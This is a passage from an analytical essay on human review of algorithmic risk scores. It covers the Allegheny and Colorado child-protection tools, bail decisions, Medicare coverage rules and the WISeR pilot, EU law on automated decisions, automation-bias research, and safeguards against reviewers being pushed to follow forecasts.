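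A score of 18 or more on the removal model makes investigation the default. The worker then sees the case labelled a "mandatory screen-in" but can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval. Below 18, the worker decides alone. A displayed score of 20 does not trigger the default if it comes from the model for repeat reports.

Workers changed their decisions after the tool arrived, but they still often overrode it. The overall share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45%, while the share among families that met the condition for the default rose from 58% to 71%. When the "mandatory" label appeared on the screen, workers investigated 66% of the families, so they and their supervisors overruled the label in about a third of these cases.

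### When the wrong score was on the screen

A software fault then caused some database queries to wrongly return zeros, so the screen sometimes displayed a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and checked whether workers' decisions had followed the displayed score or the correct one.

Workers followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one. Among calls with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. They investigated families who should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate however low the displayed score was. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, and investigated 57% of the families who had the label by mistake, compared with 66% of all families who had it.

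Investigators' later decisions suggest that the call workers had chosen well. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose displayed score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. But the call workers and investigators belonged to the same agency, so a shared belief could have affected both groups' decisions.

Catching a faulty score is also easier than improving on a sound one. Workers could see the correct figures in the records the model was supposed to use. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so newer staff might check the records less. Some mismatches arose because the facts of a case changed, for instance when investigators identified a different person as the abuser. A recalculated score could include something nobody knew at the time of the call, though De-Arteaga and colleagues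 think this had less effect than the false zeros.

The study does show that needing a supervisor's approval did not stop workers from overruling bad scores. Having to justify a change deterred caseworkers in Poland, but those in Allegheny could cite specific evidence from the caller's account and the records when they asked for approval.

### Racial disparities with and without workers

Allegheny's workers also seem to have reduced the racial disparities that the score alone would have produced. According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Cheng and colleagues found in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) that decisions based only on the tool's predictions were racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding mistaken ones.

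Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) reached a similar conclusion and added a comparison with the years before the tool. Racial and economic disparities were much smaller when workers made decisions with the score than they would have been under the score alone, but about the same as before the county introduced the tool.

A smaller racial gap in investigations is an improvement if workers are sparing Black families who pose no danger an intrusive visit, but not if they are missing Black children who are being hurt. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of harm that does not come from the agency's own decisions.

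### Objections to the tool and the county's answers

One of the main weaknesses of the Allegheny model is the outcome it predicts. Removal from home is a proxy for danger, as cost was for illness in the hospital score, so an accurate forecast will repeat any tendency to remove Black children more readily than white children in the same danger. Research discussed in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* makes the broader criticism that families in the system already face heavy surveillance and arbitrary decisions, and that these become part of tools like Allegheny's.

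The data are also a concern because people who use public benefits or mental-health services leave records that the model can count, while richer parents who pay privately may not. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, among families who met the condition for the default, the investigation rate did not vary with neighbourhood poverty. This is reassuring about how workers treated these families, but it does not show that the right families met the condition.

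*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) names Richard Wexler as a long-standing critic of such tools. It also gives the agencies' argument that data-based decisions could be considerably better for children and families. Allegheny obtained an ethical analysis from researchers Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill before the launch and an independent evaluation of the tool's effects afterwards. It also let researchers study the software fault and publish their findings, which De-Arteaga and colleagues note is unusual.

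According to the evidence review in *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), the independent evaluation found that racial disparities in the county's interventions had decreased, but its findings on children's welfare were less clear. Fogliato and De-Arteaga, by contrast, found no change in disparities. Both studies compared periods before and after the launch, so other changes in those years could have affected the results.

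### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills avoided this problem by running a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. They also measured harm with hospital records, which neither the model nor the workers had seen. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. Workers could see the scores for some households but not others, chosen at random, and each household stayed in the same group if it was reported again.

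Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. It based the score mainly on the family's history with child protection and did not use the new allegation. There was no default or cut-off, and workers did not have to look at the score, but according to their notes they did so in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

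Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.03 fewer per child against an average of 0.17. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 43% to an increase of 2%, so this result alone is not conclusive. An index combining six hospital measures associated with maltreatment was 0.05 of a standard deviation lower (p = 0.046), and all six measures moved in the same direction. The share of children with the worst 1% of index values was 60% lower, though Grimon and Mills had not planned that comparison. They found no clear change in repeat reports or removals, and the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large effect on removals.

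The teams achieved this by choosing differently among families with similar scores. They investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and the rate hardly varied with the score. When investigators visited, they found an injury for about 11% of children in the group with scores, compared with 6% in the other. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards.

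Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. The teams' notes fit this explanation. With the score available, workers more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a problem was new. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the teams noted uncertainty.

There was also good reason not to follow the score directly. Like Austria's forecast of a jobseeker's chances, it predicted an outcome, not the benefit of intervening. In the previous year, investigators had already visited 30% of the children with the highest score, so another visit to them might have added little.

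Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened without human judgment by simulating, in the group without scores, a rule that investigated the 30% of children at highest predicted risk. They assumed, in the rule's favour, that no child would have been harmed by losing an investigation that workers had carried out. Even so, workers with the score did at least as well as the rule under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The rule would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children, with no sign that it would have reduced harm more.

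A default like Allegheny's would probably have added little in Colorado. Children with a score of 20 whom the teams chose not to investigate later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool, but only 0.1 above with it. Teams using the tool had already found most of the endangered children whom a compulsory investigation might have caught.

The trial provides weaker evidence about race, because only 170 of the children were Black. Without scores, Black children with below-average risk were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children at similar risk. This gap largely disappeared when scores were available, with no detectable rise in harm. Some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

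### Why the results differ

| Setting | What staff knew that the model did not | What an override cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia sentencing | How much blame the defendant deserved | Nothing to refuse diversion; a written reason to grant it above the cut-off | No fall in imprisonment or reoffending |
| Bail in a mid-Atlantic city | Details of the charge, the defendant's circumstances, an officer's comments | Nothing | 90% of judges did worse than the score |
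| Allegheny hotline | What the caller said, and the correct records | A supervisor's approval if investigation was the default | Workers corrected many wrong scores |
| Colorado trial | What the caller said | Nothing | Less harm to children than without the score |

Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had a score with the score alone, while the Colorado trial compared workers who had a score with workers who did not. Bail judges might also have done better with the score than without it, even though most would have done better still by following it. The evidence that workers did better than the score comes from the less certain simulation, not from the trial's main result.

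Even so, the child-protection workers had an advantage over the bail judges because they could consider the new allegation, which neither child-protection model used and which may be the most important fact in the case. A child with no history will have a low score even if a teacher has just seen burns on her arm. Bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and the model had already used the defendant's criminal record and pending charges. The best judges showed that the remaining facts could help, but the others had many chances to misread them. The Colorado workers also decided in teams, where a colleague could question a hasty impression, though the trial did not compare teams with individuals.

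How hard it is to override the score does not explain the pattern. Bail judges and Colorado's teams could both depart from the score freely, but with opposite results. Allegheny's approval rule may have filtered out weak overrides, but the county applied it to every case above the threshold, so there is no similar group of cases without the rule for comparison.

Few of these decision-makers could learn whether an override had been right. A bail judge may hear that a released defendant was arrested again, but can never find out whether a detained one would have behaved. This encourages caution, and the weaker judges' reaction to other defendants' arrests suggests that they drew the wrong lessons from what they did hear. In child protection, an investigation shows whether the visit was needed, but the agency hears about a child nobody visited again only if somebody makes another report. Those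 reports are a poor guide to harm, since in Colorado they hardly fell even though hospital records showed less of it.

The Colorado workers do not seem to have needed such feedback to benefit from the score, since the score reduced harm about as much for children reported early in the trial as for those reported some months later. Bail judges may need it more, and Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching them which facts outside the score to consider, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail they set.

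## Laws that require individual review, and whether review works

Child-protection workers who could overrule a score seem to have used that power well, while most bail judges did worse than the score they overruled. Laws on forecasts and fixed rules rarely distinguish between such settings. Most require a person to consider each case, whether or not that person knows more than the model or has any reason to disagree with it.

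### Rules of thumb in Connecticut nursing homes

American courts faced this problem before insurers had forecasting software. In the 1970s, Medicare's private contractors in Connecticut used informal rules to decide nursing-home patients' claims for physical therapy. They stopped paying once a patient could walk 50 feet with supervision, paid nothing for amputees still waiting for an artificial limb, and seldom covered more than two weeks. Patients sued, and in *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), Judge José Cabranes of the federal district court in Connecticut declared these "rules of thumb" unlawful.

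He held that Medicare's regulations entitled each patient to an individual assessment, and that blanket rules also violated due process. He accepted evidence that other patients' experience is a poor guide to how much therapy a particular patient will need, because people recover at very different speeds. NaviHealth's forecasts are also based on other patients' experience, though they take account of many more characteristics than whether a patient can walk 50 feet.

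Cabranes required Medicare to reconsider old claims one by one, give the doctor's orders due weight, and explain in detail any refusal that went against them. He did not find that most of those refused coverage deserved it. He also rejected the patients' proposal that Medicare should presume coverage whenever a doctor prescribed daily therapy, since doctors could then hand out benefits unchecked.

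Between 1977 and 1979, the contractors made 74,815 initial decisions, about 98% of which were refusals. Patients appealed only 2.4% of the decisions. A legal-aid organisation appealed 292 therapy refusals and won 82% of them. Lawyers tend to choose strong cases, so the 82% figure probably overstates the share of refusals that were wrong. But the rules contradicted the regulations regardless of how many refusals were correct.

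The court also described a target that resembled naviHealth's. A nursing home that wrongly treated a patient as covered might have to pay for the care itself, but Medicare protected it as long as contractors later rejected no more than 5% of the days it had classed as covered. Suppose a home had 960 days of clearly covered care and two doubtful patients with 30 days each. If it classed both as covered and the contractor disagreed, 60 of its 1,020 days (5.9%) would be rejected and it would lose the protection. If it refused both, probably nobody would check, because contractors seldom examined a refusal unless the patient asked. Some homes therefore refused all doubtful claims. Medicare abolished the 5% limit in March 1986, so the judge did not rule on it.

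Rules of thumb remained in use after the judgment. The Center for Medicare Advocacy describes a later case, Papciak, in which Medicare stopped covering an 81-year-old woman's therapy after hip surgery because she had supposedly reached her "maximum potential". A judge reversed that decision too.

### When a prediction "alone" is not enough

Since 1 January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base decisions about medical need on the patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes, as well as on Medicare's coverage criteria. In a memo to insurers, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), CMS said that a plan may use software to predict a length of stay, but "that prediction alone cannot be used as the basis" for ending post-acute care. The plan must reassess the patient before it issues a termination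 notice, and can stop paying only if she no longer needs that level of care. If she files a fast appeal, the plan must prove that its decision was correct.

An insurer could therefore still schedule a review of the 81-year-old woman for day 17, but someone would have to examine her condition then. If she still met Medicare's criteria, her coverage would continue regardless of the forecast.

CMS also told plans to publish any coverage criteria of their own and not to let artificial intelligence change those criteria over time. This should stop an insurer from tightening a standard each time it retrains a model. It would not stop predicted lengths of stay from getting shorter, as they did in the retraining example, because a forecast is not a coverage criterion.

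The word "alone" allows a physician to look at the forecast before assessing the patient. The memo's answers on post-acute care cover decisions about patients, not how a plan rates its employees. A plan could therefore reassess every patient and still require its case managers to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days.

CMS planned to audit compliance with the new requirements, according to DLA Piper's *CMS issues FAQ to Medicare Advantage organizations on new utilization management requirements* (2024). In April 2025, CMS declined to adopt the further AI safeguards it had proposed the year before, but the 2024 rule stayed in force. It also confirmed that patients can appeal decisions a plan makes during treatment.

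Evidence on whether plans comply is mostly indirect. UnitedHealth says naviHealth stopped using its tool for admission requests in May 2023, a month after CMS published the rule. The timing may be a coincidence. The Acentra study of termination notices suggests that early terminations continued, though its cases may have come from appeals.

### State laws

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers state-regulated insurers. Software they use to judge medical need must take into account the patient's own history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data. Only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary.

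Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* lists Washington, Texas and Arizona among the other states that forbid insurers to deny care by AI alone. The Texas statute goes further, barring the use of an automated system to make such a denial "wholly or partly". A Texas reviewer who simply adopted a program's recommendation would therefore be harder to defend than one in a state that forbids only fully automated denials.

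These laws would not help the woman in the nursing home, because federal law largely overrides state regulation of Medicare Advantage. It overrode several of the claims in Lokken v. UnitedHealth.

### Paying reviewers a share of what they refuse

Traditional Medicare has rarely required patients to get approval before treatment. CMS is testing such approval in a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot began on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington and will run until the end of 2031, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. It could affect about 6.4 million people, according to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026). Six technology companies, which CMS encourages to use artificial intelligence, review requests for services such as steroid injections for back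 pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes. A provider can skip the request, but a company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out what the companies earn. For each refused request that qualifies, CMS takes the average amount Medicare spends on that service in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. The companies can receive up to 20% of the savings, according to a statement quoted by Courthouse News Service. By contrast, Medicare reimburses its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews.

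A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Providers can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The company is not paid if a refusal is overturned, is paid at most once per patient for each service, and pays for every repeat review itself. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or dismiss a company.

These safeguards work only if providers resubmit wrongly refused requests. Suppose a refusal saves the company $100 and a second review costs it $20. The company loses $20 if the provider resubmits and the request is approved, but gains $100 if the provider gives up. Wrong refusals are then profitable overall if more than one provider in six gives up, unless CMS detects and penalises them.

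The penalty for poor quality looks small. Low quality scores reduce payments by 5% to 10%, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS. A company that took the full 10% cut could make up the loss by issuing about 11% more refusals that are not overturned. Dismissal is a much stronger threat, if CMS is willing to carry it out.

CMS confronted the companies early, sending letters to four of the six between January and March 2026, which Hanson describes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. Arizona's contractor had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix, the Washington contractor, that its "denial patterns" raised questions, and EFF's records show that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. One request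 to a WISeR company went unanswered for 83 days. The companies that replied blamed a rushed start. The letters do not show how many patients lost care they needed.

In Texas, 62% of WISeR requests were approved at first and 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis that AASM reports. The clinicians there were evidently not just confirming the software's output. Of every 38 requests that failed at first, 22 later succeeded, though some providers may have added missing documents in the meantime. Medicare Advantage approves 92% of requests nationally, but WISeR covers only services that CMS suspects of waste, so one would expect it to approve fewer.

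The first study of WISeR's effects, summarised in the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, appeared in October 2026. It compared traditional Medicare patients in the six states with those elsewhere. Relative to other states, use of steroid injections fell by 15% over six months, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but then left out did not decline, so WISeR probably caused the drop.

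The effect on injections shrank from 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Doctors may have learned how to get requests approved, or the companies may have cleared their backlogs. The researchers could not tell whether patients lost wasteful or necessary care. Some of the fall may not reflect a judgment about need, because providers who expect weeks of paperwork may never make a request.

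Total spending will be a poor guide to whether the pilot works. Skin substitutes account for most of the spending on WISeR services, and KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* notes that a separate national price change took effect the same day the pilot began. CMS expects that change alone to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%.

In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. The temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on 11 December 2026, and opponents may try to end the pilot in the next one.

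### Europe's test for a score that decides

European law regulates automated decisions rather than particular types of care. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law.

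An organisation could seemingly avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, splitting the scoring and the lending decision between two companies would have left neither answerable under Article 22.

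An official in a benefits office who follows a score in 99 of 100 cases may not be drawing strongly on it, because she might have reached most of the same decisions alone. If she would have agreed with the score in 98 of those cases without seeing it, the score changed about one decision, but if she would have agreed in only 80, it changed about 19. The office could find out by hiding the score in a random sample of cases, as the Colorado trial did.

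A court will rarely have such an experiment, but it can still ask how long the official spends on a file, what she can see besides the score, and what happens to her if she departs from the score. If officials agree with the score 99% of the time, the office should at least have to produce evidence on these points. The Austrian court that cleared the jobseeker model in 2025 relied on this kind of evidence.

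Even if the score counts as the decision, the office can keep using it under a law that permits the practice and protects the people affected. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent instead, Article 22 entitles those people to human intervention and a chance to contest the result. If an official follows the score too closely, the remedy may therefore be review by another official who looks at the same score.

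People also need to know what to contest. In February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU Court of Justice held that they are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data produced the result, and that a formula alone is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must weigh that claim against the person's rights. Such a rule would have helped the Idaho participants in K.W. v. Armstrong, who had to go to court for access to the scoring booklet.

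The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people for public benefits or credit. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and must help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and credit.

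### Whether people can do what these laws ask

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm because they make it easier to adopt a faulty tool and then blame the employee who uses it. Green proposed requiring agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that it suits the task and that the planned form of oversight works, and to let the public review that evidence.

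A signature can also involve almost no review. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that Cigna's software checked each claim against a list of diagnoses for which the insurer considered the procedure acceptable. Doctors then signed the rejections in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

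Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the system was a simple way to check codes for common, inexpensive procedures and pay doctors faster, and that it did not stop anyone from getting care because the review came after treatment. The last point is fair, but a patient may still get the bill. If the software only checks whether a code is on a list, a longer look at the same code would add little. The doctor could improve the decision only by opening the patient's file, which takes longer than 1.2 seconds.

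Reviewers who look carefully can still be misled. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. All of them could see the scans, so access to the evidence was not enough to protect them from wrong suggestions. The Allegheny hotline workers could check a faulty score against the caller's account, whereas the radiologists were judging the same image as the supposed AI.

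*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, which fit this explanation. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the system, and to do worse than the system alone when the system was better. Many of the experiments used short tasks with little at stake for participants, so the average may not apply to a nurse who has met the patient. But a legislature cannot assume that adding a reviewer makes decisions more accurate.

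Review may be worth requiring even when it does not improve accuracy. It gives people someone to speak to and a decision with reasons that a court can examine. An agency that relies on these arguments about fairness and accountability should not also claim that its reviewers catch the model's errors unless it has checked.

### Reviewers who still have a target

Reviewers can assess each case individually, carefully and with full documentation, and still favour the forecast if disagreeing with it has bad consequences for them. Suppose 100 patients reach their predicted discharge date. After reading the files, a reviewer thinks 20 of them each have a 90% chance of needing more days, 30 have a 65% chance, and 50 have a 10% chance. If she considers it equally bad to end a stay too early or extend it unnecessarily, she extends the stays of the first two groups, 50 patients in all.

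Her employer now starts counting extensions. She becomes reluctant to extend a stay unless she is at least 80% sure, because she may have to defend the decision. She extends only the first 20. Of the 30 patients in the middle group, 19 or 20 need more days but don't get them, although she assessed every one and can give honest reasons for each decision.

An inspector who opened any of those 30 files would find a real reassessment and a defensible conclusion. The bias is visible only in the pattern across files and in the reviewer's performance goals, so a law applied to one decision at a time will tend to miss it. The 5% test in Connecticut biased nursing homes in the same way, and WISeR's payments could bias companies whose clinicians review every refusal.

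### Safeguards that change the incentive

The most direct remedy is to remove any performance measure tied to the prediction. An employer could still show staff the forecast, but judge their work by rechecking a random sample of cases and looking at what happened to the patients afterwards. It would lose an easy way to notice a case manager who lets everyone stay too long. It could keep most of that benefit by comparing total days with the forecast across the whole company, where chance has little effect, and investigating any large gap without attributing it to individuals.

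Another option is to show a range instead of a single number. In the earlier illustration, where stays average 17 days with a standard deviation of 8, about 80% of patients need between 7 and 27 days. A case manager who sees "7 to 27 days" has no reason to treat day 17 as a deadline, and a nurse does not have to explain why a patient is still there on day 20. If managers made the top of the range a limit, the average stay would fall by about 0.4 days, compared with 3.2 days for a limit of 17. However, anyone who wants a target can still use the midpoint of the range.

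Audits should cover decisions that follow the model as well as overrides. Suppose staff make 1,000 decisions and override the forecast in 50. Ten of the overrides are wrong, and so are 95 of the 950 decisions that followed the forecast. An auditor who examines only overrides finds that 20% were wrong, recommends fewer of them, and misses the other 95 errors. A random sample of 200 from all 1,000 decisions would contain about 19 errors that came from following the forecast. The auditor should judge each file before seeing the score, because the score may influence the audit too. An agency could also insert a few wrong scores, like those Allegheny's software fault produced, and correct them before anyone acts on them.

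Publishing denial and reversal rates would show outsiders some of the patterns that individual files don't reveal. The Senate subcommittee that investigated Medicare Advantage recommended that CMS collect prior authorisation data by type of service and audit insurers whose refusals rose sharply. It also wanted rules to keep predictive technology from unduly influencing human reviewers. Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, call for more transparency about how AI tools approve or deny claims. Similar data are missing for WISeR, and in June 2026 Democrats in Congress had to ask CMS for its audit results and figures on overturned refusals (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

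A federal rule required many insurers to publish figures on prior authorisation by 31 March 2026, but lets them report all services together. If requests for post-acute care made up 2% of an insurer's total, a rise in refusals of those requests as steep as UnitedHealthcare's between 2020 and 2022 would add less than a quarter of a percentage point to its overall refusal rate. The figures also leave out cases in which the insurer stops paying during a stay.

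Published rates can also become targets. An insurer could lower its refusal rate by requiring authorisation for routine services it always approves, or lower its reversal rate by conceding strong appeals before anyone rules on them. Publishing refusals per 1,000 members and the number of appeals the insurer conceded would expose both tactics. For nursing homes, the most useful figure would be the share of stays in which payment ended on the predicted day, because it would show how closely decisions followed the forecast without revealing how the model works.
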